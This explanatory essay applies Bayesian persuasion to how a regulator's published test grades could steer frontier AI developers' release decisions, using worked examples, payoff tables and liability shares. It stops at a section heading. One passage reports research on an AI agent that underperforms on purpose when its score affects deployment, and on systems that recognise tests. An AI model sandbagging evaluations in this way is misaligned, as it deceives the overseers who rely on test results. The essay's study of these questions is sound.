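# Public risk signals from a regulator and developers' decisions to deploy frontier AI models

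## What it means to steer a developer with a public signal

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The developer's deployment decision is whether to release the model broadly or restrict it by delaying the launch, limiting access or adding safeguards. If the model turns out to be dangerous, it can harm both the developer and the public, which had no say in the decision. A regulator that tests frontier models may have no power to stop a release, but it can still affect the decision through what it publishes about the tests. Economists study this kind of influence as Bayesian persuasion, in which one party influences a rational decision-maker by choosing and committing to a rule for what information the decision-maker gets.

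Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) comes fairly close to such a regulator. It is a directorate of a government department and tests models that private companies build. But it "is not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers", according to its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), so it is a regulator only in a loose sense. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run. AISI had tested a pre-release version of the newer model from 10 to 13 November, with the cyber safeguards off, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The institute published its report on 1 December, about two weeks after OpenAI launched that model, so the publication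 itself cannot have influenced the launch decision.

A developer can restrict a model and still release it. OpenAI's *path to astra* describes training Astra to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. On OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI set an even tighter boundary for accounts it considered higher-risk. The basic theory simplifies all of this to a yes-or-no choice.

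### Signals, bans, licences and fines

In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to halt foreign access to its two most advanced models. The government gave no specific details of its national security concern, according to Reuters' *US Orders Anthropic To Halt Foreign Access* (2026). Siddiqui (2026) reports in *US government forces Anthropic to pull its advanced AI models* that Anthropic disabled both models for every customer, including Americans, to be sure of complying. Anthropic thought the flaw behind the order was minor, but the order was a ban, so it had to comply anyway.

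Under a licence, the developer may not release a model until the regulator agrees. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a "release gate", where regulators would decide whether to authorise a high-risk model based on independent tests. A fine leaves release possible but makes it expensive. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) presents a game-theoretic model in which a regulator sets a minimum level of safety and penalises companies that fall short of it.

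A public signal changes only the developer's belief about its own model, leaving its options and what it would gain or lose from each the same. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes persuasion this way, as working "without changing the feasible set of actions or payoffs". Real publications rarely affect beliefs alone. A bad grade on the front page might scare off customers, and to that extent it is partly a fine. It is still useful to distinguish signals from other policy tools, as *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) does in a computer simulation of AI testing. The simulation treats publishing an advisory, commissioning an audit and imposing a sanction as separate moves with separate effects, and its audits cannot block a release.

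A public signal cannot compel a developer to act, so it can work only on a developer that would act differently if it knew the risk. A developer that bears none of the harm has no reason to hold back, however alarming the published result is.

### State, prior, signal rule and posterior

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) provides the standard model, in which a Sender chooses what a Receiver will learn. Here the regulator is the Sender and the developer is the Receiver. The *state* is the AI model's true risk, which neither of them knows when the regulator announces its rule. The *prior* is their shared belief about the state at that point. The *signal rule* is the announced mapping from test results to published values, which may be coarse, like a school's letter grades, and may be partly random. *Commitment* means that the regulator cannot depart from the rule after seeing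 the result.

The regulator announces its rule, runs the tests and publishes whatever value the rule dictates. The developer then revises its belief by Bayes' rule:

P(state given value) = P(value given state) × P(state) ÷ P(value)

The revised belief is the *posterior*, and the developer picks whichever decision is best for itself under that belief.

Kamenica and Gentzkow allow for imperfect tests by defining the state as the result of the most informative test the regulator could run, rather than as the true risk. The rule then determines how much of that result the signal reveals. This assumes that the result stays the same whatever the rule, which might not hold if an AI system can recognise a test. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) models an AI agent that underperforms on purpose when a revealed score would affect its future deployment, and underperforms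 more when the public message is more likely to reveal the score. In *Incentive Compatibility for AI Alignment in Sociotechnical Systems*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024) suggest using Bayesian persuasion to align AI with human values, with the AI system receiving the signal. When a regulator grades models for their developers, the signal is meant to persuade a company instead.

The developer also has to know the regulator's rule for choosing signals. Dughmi and Xu (2016), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Persuasion*, stress that a signal has no meaning apart from the posterior belief it produces. The developer can't interpret "red" without knowing how often the regulator gives that rating to safe models and how often to dangerous ones. If the regulator doesn't announce its rule, the developer has to estimate it from past signals and their outcomes. *Designing Inferable Signaling Schemes for Bayesian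 Persuasion* (2025) studies this problem, with safety alerts as an example. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had still not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Tests under an unreleased framework may be useful in other ways, but they do not amount to an announced signal rule.

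### A grade that is wrong half the time

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's opening example, a prosecutor tries to persuade a judge to convict. Here, a regulator tries to persuade a developer to restrict an AI model. The model is either dangerous or safe, and everyone puts the chance of danger at 0.3. The developer scores 1 for a correct decision (restricting a dangerous model or releasing a safe one) and 0 for a mistake, so it restricts only if it thinks the chance of danger is at least 0.5. The regulator wants restriction whether or not the model is dangerous, just as the prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. This exaggerates how real regulators behave, but it simplifies the arithmetic.

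If the regulator stays silent, the developer sticks with 0.3 and always releases. If the regulator discloses everything, the developer restricts the dangerous models and nothing else, so it restricts 30% of the time. The best rule for the regulator does neither. It prints "red" for every dangerous model and also, at random, for a safe model with probability 3/7. All other safe models get "green". Out of 100 models the rule gives, on average:

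| | Red | Green | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Safe | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| All models | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Half of the red models are dangerous, which is just enough for the developer to restrict them. So it restricts 60% of all models, even though it knows that 70% are safe and that the regulator designed the rule to get this result.

A developer that understands this scheme still does no better by ignoring red. If it ignores red, it releases all 60 red models, 30 of them dangerous, and makes 30 mistakes. If it obeys, it restricts 30 safe models and also makes 30 mistakes. The usual convention is that an indifferent receiver, here the developer, does what the sender, here the regulator, prefers. A regulator that doesn't want to rely on a tie can publish red for slightly fewer than 3/7 of the safe models, which makes obeying strictly better. The developer would prefer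 to obey only the true alarms, but it cannot tell which ones they are because the rule gives the same published value to different levels of risk. Economists call this pooling.

The developer is no worse off than it would be with no regulator. It gets 70 decisions in 100 right whether the regulator stays silent or uses the red-and-green rule, under which it is right on all 40 greens and half of the 60 reds. Full disclosure would have let it get all 100 right. All the benefit of the testing has gone to the regulator, which gives some idea of how much power comes from choosing the rule.

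If the regulator prints red for too many safe models, the developer stops heeding the signal. Suppose it prints red for half of the safe models. Red now covers 30 dangerous models and 35 safe ones, so the chance of danger given red falls to about 0.46, and the developer releases everything. In the extreme case, the regulator prints red every time. Dughmi and Xu note, in their version with the prosecutor, that a judge who knows about such a policy learns nothing from the message and decides on the prior alone.

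### Why beliefs must average out

The limit follows from Bayesian updating, which requires the posteriors, weighted by how often each occurs, to average to the prior. A red signal occurs with probability 0.6 and leaves the developer's estimate of the risk at 0.5. A green signal occurs with probability 0.4 and leaves it at 0. The average is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3, which equals the prior. A regulator therefore cannot raise a rational developer's estimate on average and can only choose how it varies between signals. Restrictions are most frequent when red raises the estimate to exactly 0.5, the lowest value that changes the decision, and green lowers it to 0. They then occur 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 60% of the time.

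Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that Bayesian rationality requires only that the developer's posteriors average to the prior, and that some signal rule can produce any set of posteriors that meets this condition. The regulator can therefore choose the beliefs it would like the developer to end up with, then compute the rule that produces them. For example, the probability of printing red for a safe model is the chance of safety given red (0.5) times the overall chance of red (0.6), divided by the prior chance of safety (0.7), which gives 3/7.

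A graph can replace the algebra. The horizontal axis shows the developer's belief that the model is dangerous, and the vertical axis shows the regulator's payoff at that belief, which is 1 for a restriction and 0 for a release. The graph is a single step, at 0 for beliefs below 0.5 and at 1 for beliefs of 0.5 or more. If the regulator stays silent, the developer's belief stays at the prior of 0.3, where the payoff is 0. A rule with two values splits the prior into two beliefs. Its average payoff is the height, at the prior, of the straight line joining the points on the graph at those two beliefs. For full disclosure, the line runs from the point at belief 0 to the point at belief 1, and its height at the prior is 0.3. For the red-and-green rule, the line runs from the point at belief 0 to the top of the step at 0.5, so it is steeper and its height at the prior is 0.6.

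Repeating this for every possible prior, always with the highest line available, gives the *concave envelope* of the graph (Kamenica and Gentzkow call it the "concave closure"), which is the lowest concave curve that never falls below the graph. Here the envelope rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 as the belief goes from 0 to 0.5, then stays flat. Its height at the prior is the most any signal rule can achieve.

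A signal helps the regulator only where the envelope lies above the graph. At priors of 0.5 and up the two coincide, because the developer restricts anyway, and the regulator does best to say nothing. Silence would always be optimal if the regulator's payoff were concave in the developer's belief throughout, and full disclosure would be if it were convex, but a step function is neither. In the example, a developer that would release at a belief of 0.3 will also release at 0, so the regulator loses nothing by moving some models down to green. Lowering the developer's belief after green lets red raise it enough for the developer to restrict.

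### Cheap talk, verifiable disclosure and costly signals

All of this rests on commitment, and the same two-state example gives a sense of how much. Cheap talk consists of statements that cost nothing to make, cannot be checked and bind nobody; Crawford and Sobel wrote the classic model of it in 1982. Suppose the regulator sees the test result first and then picks whichever colour it likes. This regulator prefers restriction whatever the result, so if red had any effect it would print red every time. The developer knows that and ignores the colour. Restrictions fall from 60% to zero. (Where the two sides' interests partly overlap, cheap talk can carry some information, but never more than the sender has reason to be honest about.)

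Verifiable disclosure, which Grossman and Milgrom each analysed in 1981, lies in between. The regulator can withhold evidence but cannot lie, because the audience can check what it discloses. It would publish the evidence on every dangerous model and stay silent about the safe ones, but the developer could then infer from its silence that a model is safe. The developer therefore restricts 30% of the time, the same as under full disclosure.

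The same regulator, with the same tests, gets 60%, 30% or nothing depending only on what constrains it. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove more generally that a sender does at least as well with commitment as in any other communication game. The size of the gain also makes commitment hard, because in this example a regulator whose result calls for a green signal would always prefer to publish a red one.

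Costly signalling is a different mechanism from a regulator's public signal, despite the shared word. In Spence's 1973 model of the job market, workers acquire education partly because it is easier for the more able, so a degree sets them apart even if it taught them nothing. A developer with a safe model might similarly pay for months of outside testing that a developer with a dangerous model would not risk. But a regulator can publish a red grade as easily as a green one, so its grade is informative only because of the rule used to assign it.

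### The running example

In a more realistic example, the regulator wants to restrict only some models, and the true risk *r* can be any number from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely under the prior. Releasing the model is worth 0.7 − *r* to the developer and 0.7 − 2*r* to society. Restricting it is worth 0 to both. These payoffs can be read as a benefit of 0.7 from release, all of which goes to the developer, and a harm of 2*r*, split equally between the developer and everyone else. The numbers are illustrative.

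The developer's payoff falls linearly as *r* rises, so its decision depends only on the *posterior mean*, the average risk it expects after seeing the signal. It restricts the model if the posterior mean is 0.7 or more and releases it otherwise. Society is better off with the model restricted whenever *r* is above 0.35, half the developer's threshold.

Call a deployment decision *acceptable* if it is in the set that the regulator would approve, given the model's true risk. Here that means release up to 0.35 and restriction above it. The regulator's aim is to make an acceptable decision as likely as possible, the same kind of objective that *Information Design for Hybrid Work under Infectious Disease Transmission Risk* (2023) gives a planner who wants to keep the number of people working in the office within a chosen set. Two baselines follow at once:

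| True risk | Society wants | Under silence | Under full disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.35 | Release | Release | Release |
| 0.35 to 0.7 | Restrict | Release | Release |
| Above 0.7 | Restrict | Release | Restrict |
| Chance of an acceptable decision | | 0.35 | 0.65 |

With no signal, the developer expects the average risk of 0.5 and releases every model, although release is acceptable only for the safest 35%. Full disclosure stops it from releasing the riskiest models, those above 0.7, but it still releases those in the middle band. For example, a developer that knows its model's risk is 0.5 will release it, because release is worth 0.2 to the company, even though society loses 0.3. A more accurate signal does not prevent these releases. A signal can prevent them only by pooling the middle-band models with riskier ones, so that the developer's posterior mean risk reaches 0.7.

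Full disclosure looks worse by society's average payoff than its 0.65 chance of an acceptable decision suggests. The average payoff is −0.3 under silence. Under full disclosure it is exactly 0, because the gains from models with risks below 0.35 cancel the losses from the middle band. Society would also get 0 if nobody released anything. The chance of an acceptable decision counts every mistake equally, but society's payoff is −0.02 from releasing a model with a risk of 0.36 and −0.68 from releasing one with a risk of 0.69.

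When risk is continuous, the concave envelope of the regulator's payoff, drawn over the posterior mean, correctly shows whether a signal can help but gives only an upper bound on how much. Kamenica and Gentzkow warn of this. For the regulator that only wants restrictions, the payoff is a step at 0.7 and the prior mean is 0.5, so the envelope's height at the prior mean is 0.5 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.71. To reach that payoff, the regulator would have to leave the developer certain of zero risk two times in seven, but under this prior practically no model has zero risk.

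## A rule that makes acceptable decisions as likely as possible

Because the concave envelope gives only an upper bound when risk is continuous, finding the best rule requires a different method. *Optimal Information Provision for Strategic Hybrid Workers* (Shah, Amin and Jaillet, 2022) provides one in a study of office work during a pandemic. Its planner cannot order anyone to stay at home but can publish signals about the risk of infection. The planner wants to maximize the probability that attendance is at a level it considers acceptable. *Information Design for Hybrid Work under Infectious Disease Transmission Risk*, by the same researchers, proves a fuller version of the result.

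### How workers respond to a signal

Each worker gets some value from going to the office, which varies from person to person, and faces an expected cost of

θ × c₁(y) + c₂(y)

where θ is the risk of infection, between 0 and a maximum M, and y is the share of people who stay at home. The cost falls as y rises, because an emptier office is safer. Staying at home is worth 0. As in the standard model, the planner commits to its signal rule before anyone knows θ. After the signal, the workers all decide at once.

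The cost is linear in θ and the workers are risk-neutral (they care only about averages), so their choices depend only on the posterior mean. Each posterior mean has one equilibrium share of people at home. As the posterior mean rises, this share never falls or jumps.

Suppose the planner accepts anything from 40% to 60% of people at home. The values of the posterior mean that lead to such an outcome form a single interval, say from 0.3 to 0.45. A planner with several acceptable ranges gets several intervals. The planner then no longer needs to consider the office, only how often it can get the posterior mean into the interval.

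The posterior means must average to the prior mean, but that alone does not make them feasible. A signal that occurs 40% of the time, for example, cannot leave a posterior mean lower than the average risk of the safest 40% of cases. The exact condition is that the distribution of posterior means is a *mean-preserving contraction* of the prior: it has the same mean, and one can produce it by moving probability inwards from the tails. If F is the cumulative distribution of the risk and H that of the posterior means, then

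∫₀ˣ H(t) dt ≤ ∫₀ˣ F(t) dt for every x, with equality at x = M.

Gentzkow and Kamenica showed in 2016 that signal rules can produce exactly the distributions that meet this condition.

### When to stay silent and when to warn

The best rule depends on where the prior mean, µ₀, lies relative to the acceptable intervals. The 2023 theorem covers three regimes, R1 to R3. (In a fourth, R4, the prior mean falls in a gap between two intervals, and the best rule can be more complicated.)

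In R1 the prior mean is already inside an acceptable interval, so the planner should say nothing. The outcome is then acceptable with probability 1.

In R2 the prior mean is above every acceptable interval. People are too cautious, and too many stay at home. Let *b* be the top of the highest interval. The planner publishes "low" for the safest cases, including as many as it can while keeping their average risk at *b*, and "high" for the rest. The probability of success is

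min{ f̄(b), (M − µ₀) ÷ (M − b) }

where f̄(b) is the largest share x for which ∫₀ˣ F⁻¹(s) ds ≤ x × b. In words, f̄(b) is the largest share of cases, counting from the safest, whose average risk is no more than *b*. The second term in the brackets is the bound from the concave envelope, and the first is never larger. If θ is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1 and *b* is 0.4, the planner can publish "low" for the safest 80% of cases, while the envelope would suggest 83%.

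In R3 the prior mean is below every acceptable interval, so people are not cautious enough. Let *a* be the bottom of the lowest interval. The planner now publishes "high" for the riskiest cases, including as many as it can while keeping their average at *a*. It succeeds with probability 1 − q*, where

q* = inf{ q ≥ (a − µ₀) ÷ a : q ≤ f̄(a − (a − µ₀) ÷ q) }

The rule leaves out the safest cases, one after another, until the average risk of the rest is *a*. This applies to the regulator that wants every AI model restricted, where *a* = 0.7 and µ₀ = 0.5. Once it leaves out the safest 40% of models, the others have risks from 0.4 to 1 and average 0.7. It can so get 60% of models restricted, compared with 71% under the envelope.

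Shah and colleagues also simulated 10,000 random workforces for each fixed attendance limit they tested. The best rule beat both silence and full disclosure, though only slightly when the limit was very strict or very loose. Because the simulated workers behave exactly as the theory assumes, the simulation shows how much a planner could gain if the theory is right, but not whether real people respond this way.

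### From workers to AI developers

Neither paper is about AI. The application to developers, including all the numbers in the running example, is not taken from any published source. No paper seems to have solved this problem for AI, though a few come close. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) recommends studying AI evaluations with information design, the field that includes Bayesian persuasion, but treats this as future work. In *Efficient Model-agnostic Alignment via Bayesian Persuasion* (2024), a small AI model persuades a larger one to give better answers, so the paper involves no regulator or deployment decision. The simulated regulator in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* can publish advisories, but it chooses its interventions month by month.

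Much of the mathematics for the workers also applies to the developer. The risk is continuous, the sender commits before seeing it, and the developer, like the workers, considers only the posterior mean. The share of workers at home changes smoothly, whereas a single developer with a yes-or-no choice switches from release to restriction at 0.7. The mathematics still applies despite this jump because the values of the posterior mean that lead to restriction form an interval, from 0.7 to 1.

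The differences in the setting are more serious:

- A worker who goes in and gets infected suffers the illness, while a developer may leave most of the harm to others.
- When some workers stay at home, the office becomes safer for the rest. When one developer holds back, its rivals may have more to gain from release.
- The workers know no more than the planner. Ezell and Bucknall, in *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development*, point out that AI companies often control how evidence about risk is produced and shared, and may have reasons to conceal or distort it.
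- Workers cannot make the virus less dangerous, but a developer can respond to a bad result by adding safeguards, which changes the risk that the regulator measured.
- A worker can make a different choice tomorrow. A developer that has published a model's weights cannot take them back.

The theorem also assumes that the same outcomes are acceptable whatever the risk, but the regulator wants safe models released and dangerous ones restricted. The posterior mean still determines what the developer does, but whether that decision is acceptable also depends on the true risk.

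Shah and colleagues call such objectives "stateful" and solve them by linear programming when the risk can take only a few values. In their example the risk is 0.4, 0.6 or 1.0, with probabilities 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, and the limit on attendance gets stricter as the risk rises. Workers comply with the limit only if their posterior mean is at least 0.5, 0.9 or 1.2 respectively. Under full disclosure they never comply, because each risk is below the mean needed for compliance. If nothing is disclosed, their mean is 0.7, which is enough only at the lowest risk, so they comply 30% of the time. No rule can make them comply at the highest risk, because their mean can't exceed 1.0. The best rule therefore issues the same warnings in those cases as at lower risks, which raises the mean that each warning produces, and workers comply 42.5% of the time.

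### The best rule for the running example

The running example doesn't need the linear program. The regulator publishes "red" for every AI model with a risk above 0.4 and "green" for the rest. Red models have an average risk of (0.4 + 1) ÷ 2 = 0.7, which is just enough for the developer to restrict them. Green models average 0.2, and the developer releases them. The only unacceptable decisions are releases of models with risks between 0.35 and 0.4, which make up 5% of all models, so a decision is acceptable with probability 0.95.

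No rule does better, even a partly random one. A decision is acceptable if the developer releases a model with a risk of at most 0.35 or restricts a riskier one. Acceptable releases can make up at most 35% of all cases, because only 35% of models are that safe. Let *q* be the share of all models that the developer restricts. It restricts a model only after a signal that leaves a posterior mean of at least 0.7, so the restricted models must have an average risk of at least 0.7. The riskiest share *q* of models has an average risk of 1 − q/2, the highest for any group of that size. Therefore 1 − q/2 ≥ 0.7, which means *q* is at most 0.6, so acceptable decisions can make up at most 0.35 + 0.6 = 0.95 of all cases.

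The regulator has to let through the least risky of the models above 0.35 to get the developer to restrict the rest. If it drew the line at 0.35, where society would want it, red models would have an average risk of 0.675, the developer would release all of them, and the probability of an acceptable decision would drop to 0.35. Setting the line slightly too high reduces that probability much less than setting it slightly too low, so a regulator that is unsure of the developer's exact threshold should lean towards leniency. Moving the line up to 0.42 lowers the probability only to 0.93 and raises the average risk of red models to 0.71, which leaves a small margin.

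The chance of an acceptable decision ignores how bad the mistakes are, but this rule also does well on average payoffs:

| | Chance of an acceptable decision | Society's average payoff | Developer's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0.35 | −0.30 | 0.20 |
| Full disclosure | 0.65 | 0 | 0.245 |
| Red above 0.4 | 0.95 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Regulator decides | 1 | 0.1225 | 0.184 |

Red above 0.4 gives society the highest average payoff of any signal rule, and nearly as much as society would get if the regulator made every decision itself. The average harm to everyone other than the developer falls from 0.5 under silence to 0.08. The developer gets exactly what it would get under silence, so in this example all the benefit of testing goes to the public. The developer would choose full disclosure instead.

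### How much of the harm the developer bears

All of this assumes that the developer bears half of the harm. If it instead bears a share *s* of the total harm, 2*r*, release is worth 0.7 − 2*sr* to it, and it restricts the model when the posterior mean reaches 0.35 ÷ *s*. The posterior mean cannot exceed 1, the greatest possible risk, so a developer with a share below 35% will release the model whatever the regulator publishes. At exactly 35%, it would restrict the model only if it were certain that the risk was 1.

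| Developer's share of the harm | Restricts at a posterior mean of | Acceptable under full disclosure | Best cut-off | Acceptable under best rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 35% | Never | 0.35 | None works | 0.35 |
| 40% | 0.88 | 0.48 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 45% | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| 50% | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.95 |
| 52% | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 100% | 0.35 | 1 | 0.35 | 1 |

The signal goes from useless to perfect over a narrow range, as the developer's share of the harm rises from 35% to 52%. The exact numbers depend on the example, but with any payoffs like these, a signal can work only if that share is greater than the developer's benefit from release divided by the worst possible total harm. Here that lower limit is 0.7 ÷ 2, or 35%. If the worst case were ten times as bad and the benefit the same, the limit would be 3.5%.

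That is encouraging for catastrophic risks only if the developer would actually pay its share of a catastrophe. A company can't lose more than it has, and lawyers call it "judgment-proof" if its assets would not cover the damages it might owe. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists this first among the distortions that can make companies careless. The prospect of a government bailout limits losses in a similar way. If the developer in the running example could never lose more than 0.7, release would never leave it worse off, so it would release the model whatever the signal. If it could lose at most 0.8, the best cut-off would rise from 0.40 to 0.48 and the chance of an acceptable decision would fall from 0.95 to 0.87. Strictly, the posterior mean would also no longer be enough to predict the developer's choice, because the developer would not care about any increase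 in risk beyond the cap.

The share of the harm that a developer actually bears is hard to estimate. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, model a developer that may suffer from its own algorithm just as one household does. With N households, its share of the harm to others and itself is 1 ÷ (N + 1), which is practically nothing in a country of any size. Any larger share has to come from liability and reputation. Reputation works imperfectly because an accident also damages companies that didn't cause it. Trout expects an AI equivalent of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident to hurt the whole industry's reputation. A developer that passes its losses to an insurer also has less reason to be careful. Guerreiro and colleagues report that major insurers have been trying to exclude AI liabilities from corporate policies, which would leave more of the losses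 with the companies. Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, argues that by monitoring their clients and setting conditions, insurers can more than make up for the carelessness they cause, though he thinks this would take a carefully designed insurance mandate.

Developers sometimes hold back without an order. In April 2026 Anthropic announced a restricted release of its Claude Mythos model, which Guerreiro and colleagues treat as an example of a company testing for risks before wider deployment. This suggests the share is not always negligible, although a company can also have commercial reasons for a slow launch.

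Liability and signals work best together. At a liability share of 52%, a developer that receives no signal about its model still releases everything, because the prior mean of 0.5 is well below its threshold. Under full liability and with no signal, it restricts everything, including the 35% of models that society wants released. It is then too cautious, like the workers in R2, and a green signal changes its decision.

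Optimism about harm has the same effect as bearing a smaller share of it. Suppose a developer bears half of the harm but believes that the total harm at any level of risk is 30% lower than the regulator thinks. It behaves like a developer with a share of 35%, and a signal about *r* cannot change that. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that developers are at least as optimistic as society about the harm they cause, and cite disagreement among leading AI researchers about the risks.

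### What a crude test can still achieve

The analysis so far assumes that the regulator can measure risk exactly, but real tests are less precise. Suppose a test shows only whether a model's risk is above or below 0.5, and the regulator publishes the result. The developer restricts models that fail, because their average risk is 0.75, and releases models that pass, because their average risk is 0.25. The only mistakes are releases of models with risks between 0.35 and 0.5, so the chance of an acceptable decision is 0.85.

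A more sophisticated signal rule would not help here. The regulator could publish red for up to one in nine of the models that pass, and the developer would still obey. But 70% of the models that pass have risks below 0.35, so most of the extra restrictions would be mistakes.

Publishing this crude result in full gives a 0.85 probability of an acceptable decision, compared with only 0.65 for publishing an exact measurement. A regulator that has to publish everything it learns would therefore be better off with the crude test, because its results already pool models with different risks. The test's cutoff matters a great deal, though. A test that showed only whether the risk was above 0.35 would be useless, because the models that failed would have an average risk of 0.675. That is too low for the developer to restrict any of them, and the regulator could not single out the more dangerous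 ones.

Random errors instead weaken the signal by pulling every posterior mean towards the prior mean. Suppose one result in ten is a random number unrelated to the model's true risk, and nobody can tell which. A measured risk of 1 then leaves a posterior mean of only 0.95. The best cut-off rises to a measured risk of about 0.44, and the chance of an acceptable decision falls to 0.87. If more than 60% of results were random, even a measured risk of 1 would leave the posterior mean below 0.7, and no signal could work.

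### Why not simply forbid dangerous releases?

A regulator with an exact test and the power to forbid release would allow it when the risk is at most 0.35 and forbid it otherwise, so every decision would be acceptable. Compared with the best signal, this raises the probability of an acceptable decision from 0.95 to 1 and society's average payoff from 0.12 to 0.1225, a small gain for a large increase in the regulator's power. But if the developer bears less than 35% of the harm, the power to forbid raises that probability from 0.35 to 1, so the case for approval rules is strongest where developers bear the least of the harm.

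Guerreiro and colleagues work out such a scheme in detail. In the first stage the regulator either allows full release or limits the developer to a beta test, a trial with a restricted number of users. In the second stage it looks at what the trial revealed and either approves wide release or orders the developer to withdraw the product. Let *v* be what a user gains from the product after allowing for any harm to that user, and *e* the harm that each additional user is expected to cause each household. If χ is the developer's own exposure, measured in households, then

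- the developer wants to release when *v* ≥ χ × *e*
- the regulator approves when *v* ≥ (N + χ) × *e*

Models between these two thresholds form the same kind of middle band as in the running example. A regulator that can only send signals has to pool these models with riskier ones to prevent their release, while an approval rule can forbid it directly.

The scheme also works when the developer disagrees with the regulator about the risks. Making companies pay for the damage they cause works in the model if everyone has the same beliefs, but an optimistic developer expects to pay too little and releases too much. The regulator could correct for this with a tax set in advance, but it would need to know what the developer believes, and developers would pretend to be pessimistic to lower their tax. An approval rule is more robust than a signal because it does not depend on the developer's beliefs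 and does not require the regulator to commit to a policy in advance. The regulator in the model chooses its policy afresh at each stage and still reaches the social optimum.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025) argue in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier version of the paper, that banning high-risk products would not be enough. Developers would still expose more people to moderately risky products, in both testing and release, than is good for society, so the regulator also sets the size of the trial. If a release cannot be reversed, the trial serves no purpose, and the regulator has to allow or forbid the product based on what it already expects.

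The claim that this reaches the social optimum depends on how welfare is judged. Guerreiro and colleagues judge it by the planner's own beliefs, so a regulator that follows those beliefs does well almost by definition. If the regulator is mistaken or has other aims, an approval rule puts its errors into effect. If the regulator that wants every model restricted can forbid releases, it stops them all, and society gets 0. If it can only send a signal, the most it can do is publish red for models above 0.4, which is the rule a public-spirited regulator would choose, and society gets 0.12. As in the red-and-green example, a developer that understands the rule and shares the regulator's prior does at least as well as it would with no signal, which limits how much a bad regulator can harm the developer.

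Approval also needs good tests. With the crude test that divides models at 0.5, a regulator that could forbid release would do no better than one that published the result, because the same models would be released either way. *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes approval regulation for frontier AI, describes an effective certification plan as unlikely without significant advances in evaluation. Binding rules can also reduce safety when they are weak or aimed at the wrong company. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, a low minimum standard that applies only to the companies adapting a general-purpose model, and not to the company that built it, can make the final product less safe than no standard would.

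## How few values the signal needs

The best rule in the running example publishes only two values, red for AI models with a risk above 0.4 and green for the rest. A finer scale carries more information, but with a single developer that knows no more than the regulator, the extra values never help and can do harm.

### One value for each decision

Suppose the regulator instead publishes green for risks below 0.6, amber from 0.6 to 0.8 and red above 0.8. Amber models have an average risk of 0.7 and red models 0.9, so the developer restricts both. If the regulator drops amber and publishes red for every model with a risk of 0.6 or more, the developer expects a risk of 0.8 and still restricts them all.

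The same merger works for any two values that lead to the same decision. Let D(r) be what the developer gains by restricting a model with risk *r* instead of releasing it, which is r − 0.7 in the running example. After any value, the developer restricts if its expected gain, the average of D given that value, is at least 0. If amber occurs with probability p₁ and red with probability p₂, the expected gain after the merged value is

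(p₁ × expected gain after amber + p₂ × expected gain after red) ÷ (p₁ + p₂)

This is a weighted average of two numbers that are both at least 0, so it is also at least 0, and the developer still restricts. The regulator loses nothing, because its payoff depends only on each model's true risk and the developer's decision, and the merger changes neither. The regulator can keep merging values until only one is left for each decision. The signal therefore needs at most two values if the developer chooses between release and restriction, and at most four if it chooses between full release, release with safeguards, limited access and delay.

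Kamenica and Gentzkow call a signal "straightforward" if each value recommends an action and the receiver always takes that action. They prove that a sender can do as well with a straightforward signal as with any other.

A merger can also leave room for improvement. The merged red grade has an average risk of 0.8, more than the developer needs, so the regulator can lower the line from 0.6 to 0.4 and still get every red model restricted. Splitting a grade can have the opposite effect:

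| What the regulator publishes | What the developer restricts | Chance of an acceptable decision |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | 0.35 |
| Two grades, line at 0.4 | Risks above 0.4 | 0.95 |
| Three grades, lines at 0.6 and 0.8 | Risks above 0.6 | 0.75 |
| Three grades, lines at 0.4 and 0.7 | Risks above 0.7 | 0.65 |
| The exact risk | Risks above 0.7 | 0.65 |

Lines at 0.4 and 0.7 split the best rule's red grade in two. Models in the new middle grade have an average risk of 0.55, so the developer releases them, and the regulator does no better than if it had published everything.

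If a test has *n* possible results, the regulator also needs at most *n* values, however many options the developer has. *Persuading Risk-Conscious Agents* (Anunrojwong, Iyer and Lingenbrink, 2022) notes that this bound also goes back to Kamenica and Gentzkow. It follows from the shape of the concave envelope. With two results, the envelope over the prior is at most a straight line joining two points on the graph, and each point corresponds to the belief that one value produces. With three results, beliefs fill a triangle instead of a line, and a flat piece of the envelope needs at most three corners. So a regulator with a pass-or-fail test never needs more than two values, even for a developer with four options. In the running example, the risk can be any number from 0 to 1, so only the number of options limits how many values the regulator needs.

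When the developer has private information, the regulator may need more values than the developer has options, because the regulator no longer knows which decision a value will lead to. A later example needs three values for a yes-or-no choice. *Optimal disclosure of information to privately informed agents* (Candogan and Strack, 2023) shows that even with private information, the best rule can group the states so that the spans of any two groups are either nested or separate.

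### Counting acceptable intervals

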